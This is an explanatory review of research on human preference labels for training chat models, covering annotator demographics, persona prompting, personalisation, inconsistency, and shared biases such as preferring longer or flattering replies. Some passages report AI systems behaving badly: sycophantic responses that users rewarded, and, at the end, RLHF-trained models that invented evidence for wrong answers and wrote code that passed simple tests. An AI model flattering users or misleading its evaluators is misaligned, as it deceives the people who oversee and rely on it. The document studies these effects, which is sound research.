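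### How much variation background explains

Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, measured how much of the variance in ten sets of labels, for qualities such as toxicity, politeness and irony, could be explained by annotators' characteristics. Their regression gave each text its own baseline and estimated how far an annotator's characteristics moved the label up or down. Those characteristics explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variance. For comparison, the figure was 72% when they modelled how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election. If people were divided into two equal groups, 10.6% would mean that 66% of one group and 34% of the other chose a given label, and 72% would mean that 92% of one group and 8% of the other voted for a given candidate.

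Both of those figures draw on information about people's attitudes and behaviour as well as their demographics. Among the datasets with only basic demographics, the highest figure was 9.7%, for judgements of whether an action was socially acceptable. For judgements of how polite emails were, the figure was 1.4%, equivalent to a 56/44 split.

One of the ten datasets comes from Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, who found that racist beliefs alone accounted for about 26% of the variation between people in how offensive they found anti-Black posts. In Hu and Collier's analysis, all the recorded characteristics together explained only 4.5% of the variation in single labels on many kinds of post. The larger figure comes from a different round of labelling and covers differences between people on one subject, chosen because racist beliefs were likely to matter there.

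Hu and Collier's regression also assumes that a characteristic has the same effect on every text. If religious annotators gave higher scores to prayers and lower scores to jokes about prayer, the two effects could cancel out. This is a serious limitation for preference labels. A preference label compares two responses, so background can change it only by affecting the two differently. The regression leaves out such effects, so its figures could overstate or understate how well background predicts preference labels.

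More recent studies also find weak links between background and judgement. For *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026), 34 American crowdworkers labelled 1,000 posts about the 2024 US election. The strongest link was between a worker's political ideology and whether they labelled a post as speculation, with a Cramér's V of 0.27. Squaring that gives about 7% of the variance. Cramér's V for ideology was 0.17 for hate speech and 0.06 for conspiracy theories.

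Even these values are probably too high. Only one worker was very conservative and only three were Republicans, so an apparent group difference could reflect the habits of just one or two people. The researchers' test also treats about 3,000 labels as independent, although each worker supplied around 88 of them.

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, asked people questions closer to those that annotators of chat models face. Their 550 participants, mostly in the United States and the United Kingdom, chose the better of two pieces of advice in about 2,300 everyday dilemmas, such as whether a manager who fears layoffs should admit it to the team or hide it. In every dilemma, one option expressed a trait such as empathy or assertiveness. Ten people judged each dilemma.

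Women chose the empathetic option 41% of the time and men 43%. The figure was 42% in both England and the United States. The researchers describe the choices as consistent across ages, genders and nationalities, but they do not report a statistical test. People aged 18 to 34 chose the empathetic option 47% of the time, compared with 41% or 42% in the older groups, and that gap may well be real. Groups with similar averages could also differ on particular dilemmas, for example if women more often recommended empathy towards friends and men more often recommended it towards colleagues.

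### Predicting strangers and people with a track record

Another test of background is whether it helps a model predict labels it has not seen. Orlikowski and colleagues tried this with 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 Americans. Their basic model had a separate layer for each annotator, trained on that person's own labels, about 22 on average. A second version added layers for groups, such as women or people aged 25 to 34. A third version kept the added layers but assigned people to groups at random, to check whether any improvement came only from the model being larger.

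The group layers made no significant difference. For women's labels, the basic model scored 62.2 out of 100, the version with real groups 62.3 and the version with random groups 62.4. For men's labels, the scores were 68.0, 67.7 and 67.6.

Background could still be useful despite these results. The model already had each person's past labels, which would reflect any effect of age or gender along with everything else about how that person judges. Orlikowski and colleagues note that a group's average can serve as a starting guess. A fairer test of that use is to predict people's labels from their background alone.

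Cai and Zafarani (2026), in *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, ran such a test on a large hate speech dataset, with no annotator appearing in both the training and test data. They measured how often a classifier scored a randomly chosen "hateful" label higher than a randomly chosen "not hateful" one. Guessing would give 50%.

The benefit of adding demographics depended on how the data was divided. In one division, adding them changed the score from 92.26% to 92.25%. In another, the same method raised the score from 64.73% to 66.01%. Shuffling the demographics between annotators lowered it to 64.54%, so the improvement depended on matching each annotator with their own background.

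Across 1,400 random divisions, demographics tended to help most when annotators mostly agreed on the training texts but often disagreed on the test texts. Cai and Zafarani's explanation is that group patterns are easier to learn from consistent training labels, and that they account for more of the variation in labels when the test texts are disputed. When a post is plainly hateful, its wording is enough to predict the label. They therefore built a model that starts from the text and uses demographics mainly when the text alone does not give a confident prediction. With the same underlying language model, this raised the score by 0.3 points on the hate speech dataset and by 4.2 points on a smaller dataset of offensive comments.

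A model that improves a lot when given demographics can still predict less accurately than one given only the text. Adding demographics raised one small language model's score on the offensive comments by 7.5 points, from 61.4% to 69.0%, but another model scored 71.6% with the text alone.

Some of the stronger results in favour of background also use more than demographics. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) reports a 22% improvement in predicting individual ratings of offensiveness with a model that used both demographics and survey answers. A version with only a person's race, opinions about toxic content and use of social media did about as well as one with full demographics. Asking people for their opinions about toxic content may therefore make some of the more intrusive demographic questions unnecessary.

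*Learning Who Disagrees* (Shetty, Weerasooriya and colleagues, 2026) makes one of the strongest recent cases for using demographics. Its model, DiADEM, represents each of an annotator's characteristics as a set of numbers and learns how much weight to give each characteristic. It then combines these numbers with others that represent the text, partly by multiplying them, so age can matter a great deal for one conversation and very little for another. Hu and Collier's regression cannot represent such effects. Training also penalises DiADEM for misjudging how much people disagree about each item.

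DiADEM did substantially better than language models acting as judges and than other neural networks on the DICES safety ratings and a dataset about political offence. Its predictions of how much people disagreed about each DICES conversation correlated at 0.75 with the actual disagreement. It gave the most weight to race and age on both datasets.

That correlation shows that DiADEM is good at recognising divisive conversations, but not that it can predict which side each person will take. A model could correctly predict a 50/50 split and still be unable to guess any one person's answer. The paper's summary of its results also doesn't include how much worse DiADEM would do without demographics, so some of its advantage may come from the new training method.

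In an earlier competition entry, *McMaster at LeWiDi-2025* (Sawkar, Shetty and colleagues, 2025), members of the same team found that combining characteristics helped, but a single one sometimes worked best. Xu, Derricks and colleagues, in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, send each text through different parts of a neural network depending on the annotator's demographics. Their results were strongest on datasets where annotators disagreed a lot, which fits Cai and Zafarani's finding about disputed texts.

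For some purposes, a developer needs only the group's view. In *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks*, Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026) argue that when a post attacks a particular group, the judgement of people in that group may deserve priority. Their model improved predictions of how groups would rate toxicity, and the only information it needs about each annotator is their group. As the 55/45 example shows, a model can be nearly always right about a group's view and still be of little use for predicting the judgements of its members.

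### Asking a language model to answer as someone else

Training a special model requires many labels from people with known backgrounds. In a cheaper method, called sociodemographic prompting, researchers describe an annotator in a prompt, for example as a Black woman with a college degree, and ask a language model to judge as that person would.

Occhipinti and colleagues tested 23 open models on ratings of politeness, intimacy and offensiveness. For each text, they scored from 0 to 1 how similar a model's predicted ratings were to those given by members of a demographic group. When the prompt did not describe anyone, the models' predictions were generally closest to the ratings of White annotators and of annotators with a college degree.

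Asking models trained to follow instructions to answer as a Black annotator made their ratings less similar to Black annotators' ratings, by 0.033 on average and by 0.074 for offensiveness. Describing the annotator as a Black woman lowered similarity by 0.087 for offensiveness, the largest drop in the study. Versions of the models without that training improved for every group, so the researchers suspect that instruction training caused the drops.

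The models seem to have relied on stereotypes. Black annotators rated the comments more offensive than average by 0.052 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about a fifth of a step on the five-point scale, but the instruction-trained models raised their ratings by 0.080 when asked to answer as a Black annotator. Women's ratings differed from the average by only 0.003, but the models raised theirs by 0.039 when asked to answer as a woman. When a large Llama model judged the comment about women's bodies as a woman, it gave an 84% probability to "not offensive at all", which two of the four women had chosen. It gave almost no probability to "very offensive", which another of the women had chosen.

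A model's ratings can move closer to a group's for reasons unrelated to that group's views. Before the annotator was described, the models rated emails as much less polite than people did. Adding a description usually raised the models' ratings, which brought them closer to people's ratings even when the group described found the emails less polite than average.

Giving a model more detail about an annotator did not reliably bring its ratings closer to people's. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) tested every combination of the characteristics recorded in five datasets, using five fairly small models. Agreement with people usually peaked with one to three characteristics, and using the full set was never best. For toxicity, one model's agreement, measured by kappa, rose from 0.276 to 0.323 when the prompt gave the annotator's political affiliation and whether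 they were LGBTQ. For politeness, four of the five models did best with no description of the annotator, and adding race lowered one model's kappa from 0.349 to 0.252.

Part of the apparent peak may come from choosing the best result among many combinations. The toxicity dataset has eight characteristics, which can form 28 pairs and 56 sets of three but only one set of eight. The best of 56 prompts will usually score higher than a single prompt, even if all the prompts are equally good. Still, most models did significantly worse on toxicity with the full set, and the harm from adding race to the politeness prompt does not depend on choosing the best of many results.

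Hu and Collier also found only modest gains from describing annotators to a model. They then tested survey questions that varied widely in how well people's characteristics predicted the answers, and the descriptions helped most where the characteristics predicted best. Kamruzzaman and colleagues found no significant relationship between how strongly a characteristic affected people's labels and how well a model did when told about it. But they compared only five to nine characteristics within each dataset, too few to detect anything but a very strong relationship.

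Poor results from prompting are evidence of language models' limits more than of how well background predicts a person's judgement. In Cai and Zafarani's tests on offensive comments, adding demographics to the prompt made all three untrained models worse, by 2 to 8 points, while most of the models trained on people's labels improved. The information about the annotators was useful, but the prompted models did not use it effectively.

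### Tuning a model to each person

If background is a weak guide, a developer can try learning from each person's own choices. Two years after the original PRISM study, 530 of its participants, from 52 countries, returned to test this. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, had them talk to four models without knowing which was which:

- an ordinary version of Llama with 8 billion parameters
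- the same model after further training on the preferences of all PRISM participants together
- the same model after training that also learned a short code for each participant, made of ten artificial "tokens" that the model reads before the person's message
- a Llama model whose prompt contained the participant's demographics, in some cases with a written summary of their past preferences.

Each participant had four rounds of conversation. Three used the original study's instructions for choosing a topic, and the fourth was about emotional wellbeing. In each round, they sent the same opening message to all four models, picked the best reply, continued the conversations and then rated each one from 0 to 100.

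A model trained on everyone's pooled preferences was rated 4.33 points higher on average than the ordinary model. The personalised model was rated 5.78 points higher, so about three quarters of its improvement required no information about the individual. The 1.46-point difference between the two was statistically significant, but the difference in how often participants ranked each one first was not. After the opening message, participants chose the personalised model's reply 31.8% of the time and the pooled model's 28.5%, or about 53 to 47 among those who chose one of the two.

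The models given a description of the person in their prompt did worst, averaging 52 points with demographics alone and 59 with a summary of past preferences, compared with 65 for the personalised model. Their replies were also shorter, which explains much of why they scored lower. Kirk and colleagues caution that prompting probably works better with larger, more advanced models.

The researchers also had GPT-4o play each participant and rank the same four conversations, using the person's demographics and their own account of their values and how AI should behave. Its combined rankings had a correlation of 0.99 with people's overall preferences among the four models. But it identified a given person's favourite only 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. It also ranked the pooled model slightly above the personalised one, while people preferred the personalised one.

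Kirk and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the 1.46 points. One is that people share many preferences, since training on people from all over the world did not make the pooled model worse for individuals. The other is that people tend to ask about what matters to them, so the pooled model may have learned to give religious people the answers they like by learning what people who ask religious questions prefer. If participants returned to their old subjects, the pooled model would already have done much of the personalisation.

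The personalised model also had little training data. PRISM contains about 46 ratings per participant, spread over five or six conversations, and the answers they rated were short. With more ratings, the same method might have found larger differences. Both tuned models also started from the same small Llama model, so their replies may often have been alike, and even people with very different tastes would each give two similar replies similar ratings.

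The experiment measures how much one method of personalisation improved on one pooled model. It does not measure how often people disagree, because participants wrote their own prompts and rarely judged the same replies. The average gain of 1.46 points could also hide large differences between participants. Everyone may have liked the personalised model slightly more, or one person in ten may have liked it about 15 points more while nobody else noticed a difference.

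## Personal taste, bias and unstable judgements

Tuning models to individuals added little in PRISM-X, but personal tastes and habits can still affect preference labels. Chakraborty and colleagues list "personal bias" as one source of disagreement, but the phrase can mean three things, each of which affects the labels differently.

Suppose annotators compare a short recipe with a longer one. Someone who always prefers short recipes has a stable taste. If most annotators choose the longer recipe because it looks more thorough, even though it is no better, they share a bias. Someone who picks the short recipe today and the long one tomorrow is making unstable judgements.

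| | Effect on agreement between annotators | Effect on one annotator's agreement with their own earlier labels |
|---|---|---|
| Stable tastes that differ | Lowers it | None, or raises it |
| A bias that most people share | Raises it | Raises it |
| Instability within one person | Lowers it | Lowers it |

A shared bias can make annotators agree more often without improving their labels, so a developer who looks only at agreement can easily mistake the bias for quality. If two recipes are equally good and annotators choose between them at random, any two annotators agree 50% of the time. If each annotator instead has an 80% chance of choosing the longer recipe, they agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²).

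### Tastes that last

In 2023, PRISM participants wrote a short description of how they wanted AI to behave. Two years later, Kirk and colleagues showed them those descriptions, and 92% agreed that the text still reflected their preferences. Just under half chose to edit it, usually by a sentence or two. Their habits had changed far more, as daily use of chat models had risen from 5% to 32%. However, it is easy for people to agree with a statement when they are told they wrote it. Asking them to write a new description before they saw the old one would have been a harder test.

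Repeated patterns in people's ratings are better evidence. In *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025), participants rated scenarios for their emotional qualities, and the researchers measured how each person's ratings differed from everyone else's. When the researchers randomly split the scenarios a person had rated into two halves, the same differences appeared in both. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) reports a case study in which certain pairs of annotators consistently agreed and others consistently disagreed, which random mistakes would not produce.

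In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were. Their ratings were stable when the same pair came back much later in reverse order, but agreement between annotators on overall similarity was modest (alpha = 0.373). Annotators can evidently disagree with each other while each stays consistent. However, none of these three tasks involved choosing the better response, and judgements of similarity may be steadier than preferences.

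Judgements of harm are closer to the work annotators do for developers. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people each rate the same 150 prompts from 0 (harmless) to 100. When the researchers adapted safety models to a particular person, the models predicted that person's ratings significantly better. Some differences between annotators are therefore consistent enough for a model to learn.

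### Biases that most people share

In PRISM-X, each extra 100 characters (roughly one sentence) in a model's first response multiplied the odds that a participant would choose it by 1.57. If two responses were otherwise equally appealing, one that was 100 characters longer would be chosen about 61% of the time. Kirk and colleagues focused on first responses because people talk more to a model they like, so the length of a whole conversation can be a result of their preference as well as a cause.

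Length explains much of why participants preferred the tuned models. Those models' first responses averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the ordinary Llama model. That 49-character difference would multiply the odds of a response being preferred by about 1.25. Overall, the odds were multiplied by 1.46 for the personalised model and 1.31 for the one trained on pooled preferences, both relative to the ordinary model. On a logarithmic scale, length would account for over half of the first advantage and about four fifths of the second. This rough calculation fits the researchers' finding that adjusting for length shrank both advantages, especially the pooled model's.

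A preference for longer responses isn't always a bias. These responses were only about 60 words long, so an extra sentence could often add something useful, and the preference might vanish or reverse at 600 words. Zhang and colleagues found that verbosity was the most common cause of diverging preferences, so tastes in length differ strongly even though people prefer longer text on average.

A preference for flattery is harder to defend. GPT-5.4 scored the models' replies from 1 to 10 for sycophancy, which Kirk and colleagues define as excessive agreement, unwarranted flattery and avoiding disagreement. With length and three other traits held constant, each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher on the 100-point scale. The increase was 4.88 points for specific, concrete content and 1.11 points for acting like a friend, for example by claiming shared experiences.

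The researchers didn't vary the flattery at random, so these figures don't prove that it raised the ratings. Participants rated each conversation after it ended. When a participant became more flattering, the model tended to follow in its next reply, and this link was stronger than the link from the model's flattery to the participant's. People who were already enjoying a conversation may have drawn more flattery out of the model.

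OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when it trained an update to GPT-4o partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ordinary users and then withdrew the update. Pipeline Mag's *The AI Feature That Helped Most Got Rated Least Helpful* (2026), an article written by AI, quotes the company's explanation that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses".

In a Microsoft Research experiment, 297 people wrote policy essays with an AI assistant. For about half of them, the assistant first asked about their goal and how they would break down the task. This group's essays scored slightly higher, but they rated the assistant as less helpful. They also reported a heavier workload, so their lower ratings may have accurately reflected the experience but not the quality of the essays.

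A confident tone may mislead annotators too. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo found that the assertiveness of a response skewed how many factual errors people noticed in it. In PRISM-X, however, taking a clear position instead of hedging had no detectable effect on participants' ratings and only a small effect on which model they ranked first. The two results don't conflict, because taking a side on a controversial question is different from confidently stating a wrong date.

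The order of options can affect which one people choose, even when the options are all the same. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) describes a 1977 experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason.

Recent studies of people judging chat models found much smaller position effects. PRISM-X participants ranked the model in the last of four positions best in 28.6% of trials, compared with 25% expected by chance. De Langis and colleagues found no significant preference for either position when annotators compared two responses. The bias was larger when GPT-4o simulated the participants and held its own conversations. It ranked the model in the first position best 44.9% of the time and the model in the last position best 7.2% of the time.

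A habit of choosing the last option raises agreement only if all annotators see the responses in the same order. If the order is random, two of them with the same habit will often choose different responses, and their shared bias will look like disagreement. Random order stops the habit from consistently favouring one model, but it doesn't make either annotator more careful.

Annotators may also share blind spots. In de Langis and colleagues' mouse-tracking study, people skipped more words towards the end of a response, especially in the response they rejected. Pairs of annotators who agreed had read about as much as pairs who disagreed (58% and 57% of the words). If a response has a serious mistake in its last paragraph, several annotators could all miss it and still agree.

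### Ratings with no opinion behind them

Stable tastes and shared biases affect labels in regular ways, but Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many labels may not record a preference at all, and that researchers should check for this before deciding how to combine them. They draw on a long tradition in survey research. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political questions at different times often gave nearly unrelated answers. Researchers use the term "non-attitude" for an answer that someone gives only because they were asked.

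Ghafouri and colleagues place annotators' answers on a spectrum from non-attitudes, which carry no information about values, to genuine preferences. Constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever stands out, fall in between, as do measurement artefacts, which arise when someone misreads an AI response or misunderstands the task. The researchers looked for all four in PRISM by finding people who had rated the same response to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart.

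| Type | What one person rated | Scores out of 100 | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artefact | A reply that only repeated the user's question | 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | A reply agreeing that a person who leads an insurrection can't be good | 63 and 85 | 1 |

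They recommend excluding non-attitudes or giving them less weight, and fixing the task when artefacts appear. Constructed preferences need better questions. Someone who called the reply about Kanye West balanced one time and evasive another might answer more consistently if asked only whether it was evasive. Genuine preferences are suitable for training, even when people disagree.

A changed score for the same greeting does not always mean a changed opinion. PRISM participants rated up to four opening responses side by side, on a slider that hid the numbers. A participant could reasonably give the same greeting 100 beside three clumsy ones and 50 beside three warmer ones. Repeating the whole set of responses would be a fairer test of whether opinions change.

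The classification also rests on only 44 cases and on the researchers' judgement of whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about the content. They classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues treat this pattern as support for their categories, but they had used the type of content to help assign cases to those categories.

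Generic content was probably overrepresented as well. PRISM had no planned repeats, so a case arose only if someone happened to send the same message twice and got the same reply. That is much more likely with "Hello" than with a question about abortion. The 57% figure for non-attitudes therefore describes a small set of accidental repeats with large changes in score, and is not an estimate of how many preference labels have no opinion behind them.

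### Why 19.9% and 56.4% can both be right

Ghafouri and colleagues give two different figures for inconsistency in PRISM. Overall, 136 of 683 pairs of ratings (19.9%) differed by at least 15 points, but the median annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of their pairs. These figures can differ because annotators with many pairs count for more in the overall rate, while the median counts each annotator equally. For example, if nine annotators have two pairs each and are inconsistent on one of them, and a tenth has 82 pairs and is inconsistent on 11, the overall rate is 20% but the median is 50%.

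The two figures probably also come from different sets of pairs. An appendix applies the same similarity threshold to 43,933 PRISM pairs and finds that 54.9% are inconsistent, close to the median of 56.4%. That threshold concerns the prompts, so if the larger set includes different responses to the same prompt, a person who scored a good answer 90 and a bad answer 30 would count as inconsistent, even though the task was to tell good answers from bad ones.

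This problem affects the smaller set too. The two responses were identical in only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs. In 44 of those, both responses also came from the same model, and these are the cases the researchers classified. They don't report how many identical pairs received similar scores, so neither figure shows how often people contradict themselves about the same response.

### Similar requests with different ratings

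PluriHarms has no repeated prompts, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of prompts with similar meanings. They found seven pairs, which provided 673 pairs of ratings, and judged that three of them were the same request in different words. On those three, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to do much the same while suppressing automatic shutdown.

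No view of harm obviously justifies that gap. But annotators as a group also rated the first reactor prompt higher, by 15 points on average, so the wording seems to have influenced many of them in the same direction. That is either a shared bias or a reasonable response to a difference the researchers thought unimportant.

Another pair of supposedly equivalent prompts asks how to find weaknesses in an app. One includes "without exploiting them", while the other asks for "detailed steps". Elsewhere, the researchers treat a stated safe purpose as a reason to rate a prompt less harmful, and by that rule these two prompts are not equivalent.

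Another reason for caution is that similarly worded prompts in Li and colleagues' dataset may differ in harm by design. The researchers had a language model write 11 versions of each starting prompt, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, and then selected up to two from each set.

For the four remaining pairs, one researcher decided which prompt was more harmful. In 7.9% of cases, annotators rated the other prompt as more harmful by over 15 points. One of these pairs concerns self-injury, and the researcher expected lower ratings for the version whose writer claims to want to avoid the risks. An annotator who distrusted that claim could consistently rate that version higher. In a separate survey, only two of the 15 participants (about 13%) gave inconsistent scores to reworded material.

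### The 18.6% of harm labels that flip

The paper's most consequential claim is that removing highly inconsistent annotators reverses the majority judgement of harm for 18.6% of prompts. Here, "inconsistent" has yet another meaning. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as child harm and privacy, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They then calculated

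inconsistency ratio = variance within the theme / average variance in random sets of that person's ratings

A ratio near 1 means someone's ratings vary as much within a theme as across random prompts. The researchers take this as a sign of weak or absent preferences. But prompts about child harm range from innocent to appalling, so a careful annotator should rate them differently. In the researchers' statistical model, annotators' characteristics leave some of the variation in the ratio unexplained. The theme accounts for about half of that remaining variation, and the individual annotator for only about a ninth. That is what one would expect if the ratio largely reflected how varied the prompts in each theme were.

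Annotators with ratios below the median rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful, on average, than those above it. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes judgements of harm more lenient. A ceiling effect could produce the same result.

Suppose a strict annotator rates five prompts about child harm 95, 98, 100, 100 and 100, and a lenient one rates them 20, 45, 60, 80 and 95. The variances are about 4 and 690. If each person's ratings have a variance of 900 across random sets of prompts, dividing by that gives 0.004 and 0.77. The strict annotator looks far more consistent because the scale stops at 100, even if each would repeat their own ratings a week later. Dividing by each person's usual variance corrects for people who use a narrow range everywhere, but not for ratings that bunch at the top of the scale in one theme.

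To see how this affected majority labels, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and used a score of 50 as the cut-off for harm. Compared with draws from all annotators, the majority label changed for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when they drew only from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The headline figure may combine these counts, which total 28 prompts (18.7%), although the proposed filter would remove the less consistent half.

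Some of the flips would happen anyway if the remaining annotators were simply stricter. Useful comparisons would match the groups on average harm rating or remove annotators at random. Without these, the experiment shows that the choice of annotators can change a safety label, but not that removing people with high ratios makes the label more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues say the effect of such filtering on reward models is still an open question.

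### How often people agree with themselves

PRISM-X provides a cleaner measure of self-consistency because participants both ranked the same four conversations and rated each one from 0 to 100. The top-rated conversation was also the top-ranked one in 68.8% of trials. Kirk and colleagues use this figure as a ceiling when they test how well GPT-4o predicts a participant's favourite. GPT-4o predicted it correctly about 40% of the time.

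A model can predict a person's choices more accurately than the person repeats them. Suppose someone has a true favourite among four conversations but names it only 82% of the time, and otherwise picks another at random. Two of that person's answers will match about 69% of the time, but a predictor that always chose the true favourite would be right 82% of the time. Even that predictor couldn't get a perfect score, so a developer shouldn't treat every missed label as a fault in the reward model.

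Participants gave both answers within minutes, and people may be less consistent over a longer gap. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports almost the same repeat rate, 68%, after three days, but its participants chose between two responses, so guessing would produce about 50% instead of 25%.

Even experts do not always repeat their own judgements. For *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026), experts marked errors in descriptions of video clips and later marked some of the descriptions again. Among the more common errors in Italian, their agreement with their own first pass ranged from a kappa of 0.66 for English-sounding phrases to 0.19 for a missing character name. A name is either missing or not, so the low figure suggests missed errors more than changing taste, though it is based on only 26 markings.

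Annotators can even agree with each other more than with their own earlier judgements. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two people scored how subjective 250 texts were and later scored them again. Their second scores had correlations of 0.58 and 0.42 with their own first scores, but the two sets of second scores had a correlation of 0.68 with each other. Their standards had converged between rounds, so averaging both rounds would mix two different ways of doing the task.

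People may not notice when someone misreports their choice. Wu had 50 crowdworkers each choose the better response in 20 comparisons. In four of these, the next page presented the rejected response as their choice and asked them to justify it. They failed to object in 91% of the 200 cases. One person chose a response that linked Lucifer to the planet Venus, then praised the rejected one, which called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate".

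The experiment shows most clearly that annotators can write plausible reasons for choices they did not make, which matters for datasets that collect written justifications, such as HelpSteer2-Preference. It does not show that the original choices were arbitrary. Some justifications described the response the person had actually chosen, which suggests they remembered it. Nine participants never objected during the task but described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards, so politeness or a wish to finish may explain part of the 91%.

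### Weak preferences and lapses of attention

A developer could accept that people are inconsistent and still train on their labels. If someone picks response A in 75% of contexts, they have a weak preference for A, which the Bradley–Terry model represents as a reward gap of about 1.1. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often the right way to treat constructed preferences. They object to applying it to non-attitudes, where there is no preference to estimate, and to variation that depends on the wording or order of the options.

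Their objection is strongest when the variation is systematic. If annotators choose at random between two greetings, a reward model will learn that the greetings are about equally good, which seems correct. The labels waste money but do little harm. But when opinions are weak, a shared bias can more easily decide the label. Suppose that people with no opinion choose the longer greeting 60% of the time because it looks like more effort. The reward model will learn to prefer long greetings, and collecting more labels will only make the pattern clearer.

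A simpler explanation is that people weren't paying attention. Someone who rates a greeting 10 and later 100 may have slipped with the mouse or wanted to finish quickly. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and answer clear items consistently, but present no analysis to support this. They also point out that inconsistency depends on content and wording, but this is weak evidence against inattention because people probably pay least attention to greetings and other dull material.

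The two explanations call for different remedies. Better pay, shorter sessions or a warning might reduce lapses, but they won't help when annotators have no preference, as with content like "Hi there!" For such content, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest asking only whether a response is acceptable, or leaving it out of the preference data. They also recommend an "unsure" option so that annotators don't have to invent a preference.

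### Detecting instability with repeated items

The most direct way to check whether annotators' judgements are stable is to show them some items twice. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items. The repeats should come after at least 20 other items, and in a different session if possible, so that people don't remember their first answer. In their example, 10,000 labels cost $5,000, and repeating 5% of them adds $250. Varying what annotators see the second time can separate several causes of inconsistent answers.

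| What the annotator sees | What a problem would suggest |
|---|---|
| The same comparison in the same order | A different choice suggests a weak preference or a lapse |
| The same comparison in reverse order | Choosing the same position twice suggests a position habit |
| The same question in different words | A different choice suggests that the wording matters, if simple repeats are stable |
| Two identical responses | A strong preference suggests inattention |

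Ghafouri and colleagues say that 15 to 20 repeats per person are enough to estimate individual consistency, which seems optimistic. If someone makes the same choice on 14 of 20 repeats, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points, so the result hardly distinguishes a typical annotator from one who guesses. With 100 repeats, the margin falls to about nine points. A small number of repeats is more useful for estimating the consistency of the whole group or for finding people whose answers are very erratic.

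Repeats also make it possible to separate instability from taste. When annotators choose between two responses, and their choices on different occasions are independent,

self-agreement − agreement between people = 2 × variance between people in the chance of choosing A

Suppose half the annotators choose the terminal answer to the PostgreSQL prompt 90% of the time, and the other half choose it 50% of the time. On average, an annotator who judges the prompt twice will make the same choice 66% of the time, while two annotators picked at random will agree 58% of the time. The eight-point gap comes from lasting differences between people. If everyone had the same 70% chance of choosing the terminal answer, both figures would be 58%, and all the disagreement would come from instability.

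This calculation needs repeated labels from several people on the same comparisons. Without them, it is hard to tell whether a rise in agreement reflects less arbitrary variation or the loss of meaningful differences between annotators. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), a study of video labelling, makes the same distinction.

Giving annotators the same item twice cannot reveal every bias, because an annotator who always chooses the longer response will be perfectly consistent. To detect that habit, researchers could ask some annotators to compare a response with an alternative, and ask others to compare the same alternative with a version of the response that has an extra sentence adding nothing. If the padded version is chosen more often than the original, length is affecting the labels, even if the annotators agree with each other.

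## Expertise, training and quality control

Annotators can be attentive and consistent and still choose the worse response, because they don't know enough to see what is wrong with it. Suppose a user asks whether ibuprofen is safe with blood pressure tablets. One response says yes and explains at length how ibuprofen works. The other warns that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and weaken some of these drugs, and suggests asking a pharmacist. A physician would notice the mistake in the first response, but a layperson may prefer it because it looks thorough, and would choose it again if asked later.

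Physicians could still disagree about the second response. One may think it too cautious for someone who wants a single tablet for a headache, while another may want it to name the relevant drugs. Specialists also care about things that other judges overlook. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), counselling experts rated simulated Japanese-language sessions and complained that the AI counsellor was too directive and reflected feelings only superficially. Language models that rated the same sessions often gave higher ratings for a respectful tone, clear structure and quick planning. An expert may correct an error or apply different priorities, and only the correction clearly makes a label more accurate.

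### Convincing mistakes

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how often people approve wrong answers. They compared models of about 7 billion parameters, far weaker than current ones, before and after RLHF. In one task, 35 people had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right, after seeing the model's choice and its argument. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct decisions.

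| Task and source of the reward | Wrong decisions, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers approved, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model trained on judgements of similar answers | 42.9% and 58.5% | 41.0% and 65.1% |
| Questions, with a reward model trained on general preference labels | 40.8% and 48.2% | 46.7% and 70.2% |
| Programs, with a reward for passing the two easiest tests | 31.3% and 45.7% | A rise of 18.3 points |

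RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but people approved more of their answers. The question-answering models picked out or invented evidence for wrong answers, and the programming model wrote less readable code that passed simple tests. In the first row, people judged answers less accurately than chance after RLHF.

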